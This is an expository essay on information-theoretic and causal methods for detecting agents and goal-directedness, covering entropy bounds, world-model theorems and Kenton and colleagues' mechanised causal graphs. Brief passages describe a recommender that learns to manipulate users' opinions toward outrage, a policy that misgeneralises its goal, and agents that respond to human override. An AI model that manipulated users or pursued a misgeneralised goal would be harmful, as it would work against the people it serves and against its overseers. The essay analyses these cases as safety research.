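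This does not contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, even though the theorem allows only one extra bit of entropy reduction for each bit of information. Suppose the password opens a store of a million random bits, which the system can then set to zero, while a wrong password leaves the store unchanged. A system that knows the password uses 50 bits of information to reduce entropy by a million bits. A blind system facing the same random password achieves almost no reduction.

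The blind baseline covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same string. A blind policy that always enters that string also erases the million bits, so the baseline is at least a million bits and the theorem still holds. Wentworth asks about the gain over guessing when the password is random, and the theorem does not limit that gain.

This is a serious weakness in a detector. The certified information is zero even though the system with the password has used information to great effect. Wherever a lucky guess could have a large effect, the baseline will also be large and will hide the difference between luck and knowledge.

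### Comparing a system with its own blind version

*Do-Divergence* contains a bound with a fairer baseline. It leaves the starting distribution alone, and the system takes each action as often as before, but now without regard to the state. If P is the actual distribution of final states and P_blind is the distribution that would result from these shuffled actions, then

D(P‖P_blind) ≤ I(X;A),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

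The proof compares two distributions over pairs of states and actions, the joint distribution P(x,a) in the actual system and P(x)P(a) in the shuffled version. The divergence between them is, by definition, the mutual information between states and actions. The same dynamics then turn both sets of pairs into final states, and passing two distributions through the same process can never increase the divergence between them.

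The original application was Maxwell's demon. Suppose the demon sorts all n molecules into the right-hand chamber. If it had opened and closed the door equally often but without looking, each molecule would have been equally likely to end up on either side. The divergence between these two distributions of outcomes is n bits, so the demon's actions must have shared at least n bits of information with its observations.

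For the locked store, the bound certifies exactly the right amount of information. The system always ends with the store erased, while its shuffled version would enter the correct password with probability only 2⁻⁵⁰, so the divergence is 50 bits. In the original string game, the bound certifies 0.21 bits for the two-bit player, for whom the Touchette–Lloyd theorem certified nothing, and 1.64 bits rather than 1.17 for the four-bit player.

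The investigator also needs to know how often the system takes each action, though not which action it took in which state, and must be able to calculate what outcomes the shuffled actions would have produced.

### Information about how the world works

So far the information has been about the current state, such as which string the computer picked. A system that pursues a goal also has to take actions with the right effects. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much information an optimal policy contains about these effects.

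Their environment has n states, with m actions available in each. A table of probabilities describes where each action leads from each state. An observer who knows nothing about the environment gives equal weight to every possible table. The observer then learns which policy is optimal for some reward, a number attached to each state that the system collects over time. The mutual information between the environment and the optimal policy is exactly

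n log₂ m bits.

For a maze with ten rooms and four possible moves in each, this is 20 bits.

The formula comes from counting policies. With n states and m actions, a policy that assigns one action to each state can take mⁿ forms. Swapping the effects of the optimal action and another action in some state makes a different policy optimal. By symmetry, each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties between policies require such exact coincidences among the probabilities that they don't affect the total. Learning the optimal policy thus narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the total, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

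The result holds whether the system maximises its total reward over a fixed period, a total that gives less weight to later rewards, or its long-run average reward. The reward must depend only on the state and must differ between at least two states. The observer's initial distribution need not be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions doesn't change it. But the policy must be exactly optimal and use no randomness or memory, and the system must see the whole state. Harwood and colleagues leave merely good policies for future work.

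Twenty bits is a small part of the information about the maze, since its table contains 360 independent probabilities. The formula is also the same for every goal, and even a policy that takes the same action in every room is optimal in the same share of environments as any other policy. An observer therefore has to know that a policy is optimal, and for which goal, before learning anything about the environment from it.

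An investigator can learn much more from a system that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how to reconstruct the table of probabilities from such a system's choices. Suppose an investigator wants to know the probability P that pulling a certain lever opens a door. The investigator gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: press a red button and then have the door open on at most k of 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then have it open on more than k. A competent agent first presses the button for whichever outcome is more likely. As the investigator raises k, the agent switches from blue to red at about k = 100P.

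The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for all goals with up to d steps. The error in the reconstructed probability is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = ½ and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that can handle long enough goals must therefore have an accurate model of its environment, even if it often fails. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that one can't recover anything useful about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step.

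The original theorem assumed that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions, so an agent cannot avoid needing a model by randomising. For random policies, the theorem requires δ to be below ½, and the guaranteed accuracy is lower. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough for the result to hold.

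These theorems describe the information a competent agent must have, but they do not detect goals, because the investigator gives the agent a goal and assumes that it pursues the goal well. Richens and colleagues contrast their method, which infers a model of the world from the agent's policy and goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the policy and a model of the world.

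### From low entropy to a chosen goal

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not refer to a goal either, since it treats all narrow sets of outcomes alike. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the original analysis to other measures of success, in the form of more general, convex cost functions. *Proof Explained* lists an extension to expected utility as an open problem.

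Simply replacing entropy with expected utility makes the theorem useless. A policy's expected gain in utility is an average over pairs of initial states and actions, and an average can't exceed its largest term. If the environment always starts in the state from the best pair, a blind policy can do as well as any sighted one by always taking the matching action. For example, the mouse that always goes left does perfectly when the cheese is always on the left. The certified information would therefore always be zero.

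A generalisation from August 2026 avoids this problem by keeping the starting distribution fixed. The investigator specifies a *goal distribution*, G(y|x), which gives the desired probability of each outcome y for each initial state x. The loss of a policy π is the average divergence between the desired outcomes and the actual ones:

L(π) = Σ P(x) D(G(·|x)‖P_π(·|x)).

If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss in nats is the average of −ln(probability of success) over the initial states. It is zero for a policy that always succeeds and infinite for one that always fails from some initial state that can occur.

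Let L_blind be the lowest loss that any blind policy can achieve from the same starting distribution. The theorem then takes the form

I(X;A) ≥ L_blind − L(π) − K√L(π).

The number K depends only on the starting distribution. The inequality holds, for example, with

K = √[½ Σ P(x)(ln P(x))²] + 2√2/e.

The proof compares the policy with a shuffled version of it, as in the bound for Maxwell's demon. If the policy achieves the goal distribution exactly, the shuffled version's extra loss equals the divergence between the two versions' outcomes, which cannot exceed I(X;A). If the policy misses the goal slightly, the loss still weights outcomes by their probabilities under the goal distribution rather than their actual probabilities, and the term K√L(π) accounts for the difference.

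In one example, a person decides whether to take an umbrella when it rains on half of all days. They can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home, and the goal is to go out suitably equipped. The best blind policy tosses a coin to choose between the first two actions, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Always taking an umbrella has an infinite loss, because it never succeeds on a dry day.

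Suppose the person is suitably equipped on 99% of days, wet or dry, and goes out with the wrong equipment on the rest. The loss is 0.010 nats, and K is about 1.53. The theorem proves that the person's choices share at least 0.53 nats, or 0.76 bits, of information with the weather. The actual amount is 0.92 bits. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem doesn't prove that they share any, because someone who stays at home every day never goes out suitably equipped, which is a perfectly predictable outcome. Staying at home removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty, more than the successful person removes.

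The same example shows why the theorem needs a correction term. Without it, the certified information would be 0.693 − 0.010 = 0.683 nats, or 0.99 bits, which is more than the person has.

The difference between the two theorems is also large when a system repairs faults. Suppose a computer service can fail in six equally likely ways, and an engineer has five remedies. Four of them each fix a different fault, and the fifth fixes the other two. An engineer who always picks the right remedy has no loss, so no correction is necessary. The best blind policy chooses each remedy in proportion to the number of faults it fixes. Its loss, converted to bits, is 2.25, which equals the information in the engineer's choices.

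The engineer reduces entropy by log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, because the service always ends up restored. But suppose a blind engineer always applies a remedy that fixes only the first fault. If the other five faults were equally likely at the start, the service would never recover, and because that outcome is also certain, entropy would fall by log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Under the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, this reduction is the baseline, and the certified information is only the difference, 0.26 bits.

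A practical method for finding L_blind starts with a policy that takes every action equally often, then repeatedly gives more weight to actions that make the desired outcomes more likely. The policy's loss approaches L_blind for any goal whose desired outcomes are all achievable. With m actions, the loss is within (ln m)/t nats of L_blind after t rounds. For five remedies, 100 rounds guarantee an error below 0.02 nats, although the example above reaches the exact answer in one round.

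The new theorem works best for systems that almost always succeed. Suppose the person with the umbrella gets the equipment right on only 90% of days. The choices then carry 0.53 bits of information about the weather, but with the value of K given above, the theorem certifies only 0.13. At 85%, the choices carry 0.39 bits and the theorem certifies none. The investigator must also propose a goal, which the Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not require.

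The goal distribution can describe aims that entropy reduction cannot. A card dealer who wants a thoroughly random pack has a uniform goal distribution. A blind shuffle achieves it, so the theorem correctly gives no evidence that the dealer used information. A good poker player may want to raise, call and fold with particular probabilities that depend on the cards, so a low loss can be evidence that the player is looking at them.

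### Using information without having a goal

Proving that a system used a lot of information doesn't show that it has a goal, just as a float valve's response to the water level doesn't show that the valve has one. On a related point, Touchette and Lloyd described the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control, but not all that control requires.

The mutual information in the theorem measures correlation, which can arise without the system observing anything. For example, if the same person programs both the computer's string and the player's guess, the guess can match every time even though the player never sees the string. An investigator has to rule out such a common cause before concluding that the player used the string.

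A player can also have information and still fail. In the string game, a player who always enters the exact opposite of the computer's string, such as 10011 for 01100, has all 5 bits of information but never makes a match. A blind player would do slightly better. The player's output is also as unpredictable as the original string, so neither entropy nor information is enough on its own to distinguish success from failure.

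Some goal-directed systems need no information about the state. If the cheese is always on the left, a hungry mouse has no reason to look before turning left. The theorem correctly provides no proof that the mouse used information, but this is not evidence that the mouse lacks a goal.

The goal-distribution theorem does distinguish success from failure, because the investigator specifies what counts as success, but a simple rule can still score as well as an agent. In the string game, a 32-entry table that copies whatever string it receives scores the same 4 bits of certified information as a player who understands the rules. If the game changed so that a match produced a random string, a player who wanted a predictable output and had a chance to learn the new rule would stop copying, while the table would continue.

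## Finding agents by changing how the world works

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, the player who stops copying when the string game changes is an agent, and the lookup table is not. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experimental procedure for finding agents. An investigator can use it without knowing beforehand which parts of a system make decisions or what their goals are.

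A recording of a system's behaviour can't show whether the system meets this definition, because the recording covers only the world as it was. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) makes a similar point about six typical questions an analyst might ask about an artificial agent. Observation alone could not answer any of them, and each required experiments with carefully chosen changes.

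### A mouse on ice

In the simplest example in Kenton and colleagues' paper, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to step left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike the mouse in earlier sections, this one can't see the cheese before it moves, but it can learn where the cheese usually is.

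A step to the right gets the cheese if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if the mouse slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Stepping left succeeds in the remaining 30% of cases. In general, stepping right is better by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are both above ½ or both below it.

| Chance of keeping its footing (p) | Chance that cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it steps right | Success if it steps left | Best move |
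|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

A mouse that wants the cheese will switch from right to left if an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, or makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, while a mouse with a fixed habit of stepping right will step right in every case. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to choose changes that alter the best move. Making both changes at once leaves right as the best move, and so does lowering q only to 0.6, so even a perfect cheese-seeker would keep stepping right.

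### Lasting changes and single trials

Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary, or object-level, variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the floor (p), the mechanism of U is the usual position of the cheese (q), and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. A *mechanised causal graph* shows both kinds of variable and can include arrows between mechanisms.

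If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left for a single trial, a mouse that has learned that q is 0.9 will still step right, however much it wants the cheese. A *mechanism intervention* is a lasting change that gives the system a chance to adapt. The experimenter might put the cheese on the left in nine trials out of ten from then on, wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and then record its new policy. Measuring a policy exactly would take infinitely many trials.

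Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that AI systems learning alongside one another can cycle through strategies without ever settling, which mechanised models of this kind do not capture.

If the mouse changes its policy when q changes, the graph has an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. This arrow runs opposite to the chain D → X → U, because the rule that governs a later event has influenced an earlier choice. Physical mechanisms don't usually affect one another like this. Air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, even though some countries are much higher than others. Many machine learning methods assume that all mechanisms are independent like this. Kenton and colleagues point out that the assumption fails wherever an agent is present, and they use this failure to find agents.

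### Drawing the graph

Algorithm 1 determines which arrows belong in the graph. To find out whether one variable, W, directly affects another, V, the investigator holds every other variable fixed, changes W and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does for any choice of fixed values, the graph gets an arrow W → V. The investigator repeats this check for every pair of variables, including those that represent mechanisms.

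For the mouse, this produces the chain D → X → U and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. The slipperiness of the floor and the usual position of the cheese also each have an arrow to the mouse's policy. No arrow joins the cheese's position to the slipperiness, since moving the cheese doesn't change the ice.

These arrows don't yet show what the mouse wants. It responds to the ice only because slipping affects its chance of getting the cheese. To separate ends from means, the investigator uses *structural mechanism interventions*, which change a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its ordinary causes:

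P(V | causes of V, do(m)) = P(V | do(m)).

Here do(m) means that the experimenter has set V's mechanism to m. For example, the experimenter could decide by coin toss whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. The change lasts, so the mouse can learn that its position no longer matters.

An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is *terminal* if it passes two checks:

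- The mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W after the investigator has cut W off from everything that W affects. W then matters for its own sake, not for what it leads to.
- The mechanism of V stops responding once the investigator has cut V off from everything that V affects. The response was then due to V's consequences.

Once a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to take account of the ice, and its policy stops responding to changes in p. The arrow from the ice to the policy is therefore not terminal. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut, so the policy still responds to changes in q. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square after every step, the mouse's choice makes no difference and its policy stops responding to q as well. The arrow from the cheese to the policy therefore passes both checks and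 is terminal.

### From arrows to agents

Algorithm 2 identifies the agents from the finished graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or indirectly.

In the mouse example, D is a decision and U is a utility. X, the mouse's position, is a chance variable because the mouse values it only as a means to the cheese. A model that contains only physical causes, with X affecting Y and Y affecting Z, has no arrows between mechanisms and so no agents.

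To find a decision, the investigator must model either the agent's utility or a variable that lies between the decision and the utility. This variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The investigator must also be able to make lasting changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Kenton and colleagues consider these conditions sufficient for finding decisions, but without further assumptions the algorithm may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

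A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting with a proposed graph of decisions and utilities and deriving the arrows that should exist between mechanisms. An investigator with a theory about a system could use it to predict the results of experiments.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct graph, including its causal arrows, its decisions and utilities, and how these are grouped into agents.

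| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents, with at least one decision and one utility | Agents that share a utility, agents whose decisions don't lead to their own utility, and single agents with two unrelated projects |
| Every agent does as well as it can after every change | Agents that haven't noticed a change or can't work out the best response |
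| An agent always breaks ties between equally good policies in the same way | Agents that change their behaviour for no reason |
| Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions | Things that adapt because of their consequences but are not decisions |
| The investigator can make any variable depend on its causes in any way | Systems that the investigator can alter only in certain respects |

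The proof uses an ideal experiment. Suppose an agent's decision D affects its utility U through a chain of other variables. The investigator sets every link in the chain so that U copies D, and the agent chooses D = 1. The investigator then reverses the rule so that U is 1 only when D is 0, and the agent switches to D = 0. This establishes an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. If the investigator cuts D off from everything it affects, all policies become equally good. The agent always breaks the tie in the same way, so its policy no longer responds to changes in the mechanism of U. The arrow is therefore terminal, and the algorithm labels D a decision.

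The theorem also guarantees that the algorithm never labels anything else a decision, but this follows almost immediately from the assumption that terminal arrows enter only decisions. The theorem therefore can't justify treating everything that adapts in this way as an agent. That claim is part of the definition, and anyone who doubts the definition can also doubt the assumption.

Kenton and colleagues consider the assumption about connected groups the most restrictive and the others more benign. The assumption about ties may be harder to satisfy than it looks. A real mouse might lean towards the side where the cheese usually is even when its steps make no difference. Its policy would then still respond to the cheese after the investigator had cut off its effects, so the arrow would fail the second check and the algorithm would not find an agent. Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*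 qualifies the original claim by describing the algorithm as discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Together, the thermostat and its design process do adapt, so they count as an agent.

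Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a learning algorithm adjusts a policy to earn more reward. After training, the policy is usually frozen, so it can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. But training in the altered world would have produced a different policy. So the training process is generally an agent, but the frozen policy is not. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

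The distinction matters for the coin-collecting agent that kept returning to the coin's old spot. If the researchers had moved the coin during training, they would probably have produced an agent that followed it. An experiment on the training process would therefore identify the coin as the goal, even though the trained agent was heading for the old spot. A test that includes the creation process gives evidence about what that process selects for, which may differ from what the finished system pursues.

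In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' post about the paper, the researcher Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify, since they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably would not.

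A system's place on this scale depends on what it can learn without being rebuilt. A thermostat with a little extra circuitry could check whether the room warms after it switches the heater on, and reverse its rule if the room cools. It would pass the test with the altered heater but fail most others.

A language model can also adjust its behaviour during a task while its weights stay fixed. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests how well agents built from language models explore an environment and adapt when it changes. Where the agents' assessments of how the environment worked could be compared before and after a change, they were identical in 36.3% of episodes. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. The agents' accounts of the environment were mostly correct but incomplete, and an agent could miss a change in a factor it had overlooked.

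These results show how a test of goal-directedness could go wrong, though they are not such a test themselves. A system that doesn't detect a change won't adapt to it, whatever its goal. An investigator therefore needs independent evidence that the system has detected the change before treating a failure to adapt as evidence that it lacks a goal. This is easy with people, because the investigator can tell them about the change.

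### A recommender trained on past clicks

Critics worry that systems that recommend online content push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable and so easier to show things they will click on. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 that designers reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The system would then get no reward for changing someone's opinions, and an analysis of the causal graph suggested that the design was safe.

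Kenton and colleagues found that the conclusion depends on where the user model comes from, which the original graph doesn't show. Designers often train such models on records of past users' clicks. Suppose outrage videos made past users angrier, and angrier users clicked more. A model trained on those records will predict more clicks for outrage videos, so the system will recommend them. If the videos had bored people instead, the model would have predicted fewer clicks and the system would have recommended something else.

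The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from how content changes people's opinions to how the system predicts clicks, and another from there to the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as a sign that the system influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way. Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a user model that doesn't depend on how people react to the recommendations. In that case, the path would be absent and their conclusion would stand.

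Both versions have the same graph of decisions and utilities, so Algorithm 2 discards the information that distinguishes them, and an investigator needs the full mechanised graph to tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the simpler graphs reliably show a system's incentives only if no mechanisms except decision policies respond to other mechanisms.

They also discuss systems whose actions a human can override. In general, the best policy for such a system depends on how the overriding works, so the graph has an arrow from that mechanism to the policy. The system can't see whether the human will override a particular action, but it can learn how often this happens and adapt. An earlier graph of the same problem included the policy as an ordinary variable, which could suggest that the system saw the override before it acted.

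### An actor and its critic

An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has two parts. The actor chooses an action, A. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and Q is the list of these predictions. The action affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R. The actor's utility is the predicted reward for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when that prediction matches the actual reward.

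In practice, the actor-critic system tries to influence both the state and the reward. The usual analysis implies otherwise if the graph shows the critic as the only agent and the actor as ordinary machinery, which seems reasonable because the actor only follows advice. In that graph, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's forecast to the critic's utility. The researcher Paul Christiano raised this example in 2019 as a reason to distrust such analyses.

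Algorithms 1 and 2 avoid the mistake. If an experimenter reverses the actor's utility, so that low figures are better than high ones, the actor's policy changes, so the actor counts as an agent. The critic's policy responds to changes in how actions affect the state, but the actor's policy does not as long as the experimenter holds the critic fixed. The full graph thus contains two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility, and an analysis designed for a single agent doesn't apply.

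Kenton and colleagues also gave a less detailed graph, which leaves out the critic and shows a single agent that pursues reward. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the earlier paper called this graph accurate without arguing for it, and they prove that it is a valid simplification. Suppose that the reward arrives with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1, and that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The critic's best forecasts are 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If the two reward probabilities swap places, the forecasts become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor picks action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices, and the proof shows that this holds for every setting of the probabilities. The proof doesn't cover experiments that tamper with the critic, because the simpler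 graph has no counterpart to it.

The number of agents can therefore depend on how much detail the model includes. Zachary Kenton wrote in the comments on the original post that he expected the answer to whether a system contains any agent at all to depend less on detail, but he had no results to show this.

Jørgensen and colleagues have since proved a result that supports part of this expectation. They note that anything is an agent if its utility is constant, since every action is then equally good. To exclude such cases, they define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They show that if no part of a system adapts to anything, describing several parts as one unit can't produce a non-trivial agent. The result requires that the simplified description keep the unit's inputs distinct, and that every change that can occur in it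 correspond to a change an experimenter could make to the real system.

### Agents that the method merges or misses

Kenton and colleagues describe two situations in which Algorithm 1 produces what they believe is the right graph but Algorithm 2 interprets it incorrectly. Both situations violate the assumption about connected groups.

In one example, a robot helps a human. The human knows what they want, and the robot has to work it out by watching. Both have the same utility, so terminal arrows connect all their decisions, and Algorithm 2 assigns every decision to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking for loops among the policies, because two policies that depend on each other may belong to different agents.

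Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents with a shared utility can behave differently from one. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Two separate players can get stuck on 0, because neither gains by changing alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1. If each player assumes that the other will respond to its choice in the best way, both choose 1, and describing the pair as one agent is accurate.

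The other failure concerns an agent whose decision affects its own utility only by changing how somebody else behaves. For example, a manager might praise hard-working shop assistants at the end of each day. The praise comes too late to affect that day's sales, but assistants who expect it work harder. If an investigator holds the assistants' policy fixed, praise has no effect on sales, so the manager has no reason to adapt. Algorithm 2 then labels the praise and the sales as chance variables and fails to identify the manager as an agent.

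The theorem doesn't cover managers who think this way, because it assumes that each agent finds the best response to the others' policies as they are. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence others through their policies, and how to extend the algorithm to find such agents.

### What counts as a mechanism

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt both worked on the causal definition and were later among its critics. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition depends on which variables are mechanisms but gives no criterion for what makes a variable a mechanism.

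They illustrate the problem with their own example of a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right before it moves. An investigator can treat the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that affects both the mouse's move and its success. The model then has no mechanisms, so the algorithm finds no agent. But because the position determines which move will succeed, the investigator could equally treat it as part of the mechanism that determines success. The mouse's move then adapts to a mechanism, so the algorithm finds an agent, even though the mouse and its behaviour are the same in both cases.

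In the comments on the original post, Everitt pointed to an appendix that gives a partial answer. It considers a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines and receives a payout each time. The program's policy in the second round depends on its choice and payout in the first. If we leave the first round's choice and payout out of the graph, the payout mechanism (the rule that determines the payout) affects the second round's policy directly. Merging the two rounds then gives a graph with an arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy. The investigator has to list only the ordinary variables, because the mechanisms come from the repeated rounds.

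This suggests treating whatever varies from round to round as an ordinary variable, and whatever stays the same across rounds as part of a mechanism. The position of the cheese in a given round is then an ordinary variable, while the proportion of rounds in which it is on the right belongs to a mechanism. A mouse born with the fixed rule "step towards the cheese" would not be an agent, but one that learns from its results would be.

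The answer works best for systems that face the same situation many times and learn from it. Carey doubted that there is a general way to divide the variables of a physical system, or to decide which of its internal states represent its influence on the world. Carey also thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

### Degrees of agency

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm gives a yes-or-no result, although goal-directedness comes in degrees. The algorithm draws an arrow if the system responds to even one change, so the thermostat with the extra circuitry could get the same label as a human. The algorithm could be refined to report how many kinds of change a system adapts to, and how well. Flint's robustness, applied to the effects of a system's actions, would be a similar measure.

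Jørgensen and colleagues obtained a graded result by measuring how accurately a model that treats a system as an agent predicts the effects of changes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and its citizens differ in how much they gain from their own country's pollution and lose from the world's. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting pollution levels. A model that treated each country as a single agent then predicted those levels. The researchers compared its predictions with a baseline prediction that nothing would change.

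| Voting system | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, and payments reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The 95% reduction is unsurprising because under that voting system each country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, so it is an agent by construction. The result for the median vote is more informative, since its rules don't guarantee that the country will behave like an agent. When a random citizen decides, treating the country as an agent gives worse predictions than expecting no change. The experiment was a deliberately simple simulation with no trained AI systems, but it shows that a test based on interventions can give a score as well as a yes-or-no answer.

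### Utilities and practical use

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm assumes that some variables in the model represent utilities. They treat a utility as a hypothesis about the agent, which the investigator adds to the model. The investigator doesn't have to say which variables are utilities, though, because the algorithm identifies them. If the real utility is missing from the model, the algorithm instead labels the nearest causes of that utility in the model as utilities. The result therefore depends on the chosen variables, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general depends on such a choice of frame.

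Jørgensen and colleagues also stop treating utilities as variables. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility were a separate variable in the graph, the two would be linked logically rather than causally, and an experimenter could not change one while holding the other fixed. In their version, each utility is a function of the number of bicycles, and the graph contains only that number.

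The last objection is that the method is theoretical. Kenton and colleagues did not collect experimental data. They worked out what the algorithms would find in their examples by reasoning about how an ideal agent would respond. A real application would have to vary every mechanism, including the system's own policy, and let the system adapt each time. For a frozen network, this could mean retraining it after each change. Kenton suggested grouping variables where this is too demanding. When asked about these demands, Everitt said that the main purpose was to clarify concepts, and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant".

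Some later work has used the definition in this conceptual way. For example, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses it to define "functional agency", which concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences.

Despite their criticisms, MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge an advantage of testing systems under changed conditions. A supposed goal may predict recorded behaviour well only because it happened to coincide with the real one. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze of red doors, an experimenter could check for this by painting the doors blue, but someone with only the original record could not.

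## Asking whether a goal or a rule explains recorded actions better

Investigators often can't experiment on a system and have only a record of what it observed and did. The agent-or-device test of Orseau and colleagues uses such a record to compare two explanations of the system's actions, one based on rules and one based on goals. It returns the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device.

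### Two averages and Bayes' rule

The *likelihood* of an explanation is the probability that it gives to the recorded actions, given the recorded inputs. "It follows a rule" and "it has a goal" are too vague to have likelihoods, so Orseau and colleagues average over many specific rules and many specific goals. If x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of actions, the averages are

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x) for devices and M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x) for agents.

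Here d(y|x) is the likelihood under rule d, and π_u(y|x) is the likelihood for a system that pursues goal u. The weights w_d and w_u express how plausible each rule or goal was beforehand, and each set adds up to 1. If "agent" and "device" start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x)).

The experiments used a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which the system moves up, down, left or right. A rule can take account of only two things: what is directly in front of the system (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and which way it last moved. This makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. The average covers every possible set of action probabilities in each context. If the system has been in a context n times and taken the four actions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, the likelihood for that context is

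6 × n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

and M_d is the product over all contexts. For example, a system that turns right at every step goes round a small square and uses four contexts. After 24 steps it has been in each context six times and done the same thing every time, so each context contributes 1/84. The product is about 1 in 50 million, compared with 1 in 280 trillion for guessing each move at random.

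The agent side has four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a planning algorithm uses a map of the grid to find the best moves from every position. The supposed agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the average covers all error rates ε from 0 to 1. If every step has exactly one best move, and the system makes it k times out of T, the likelihood is

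π_u(y|x) = (1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) × C(T,k)],

where C(T,k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. A system that makes no mistakes in 24 steps scores 1/25, or 1/100 after multiplying by the goal's weight of ¼.

### Six paths through a grid

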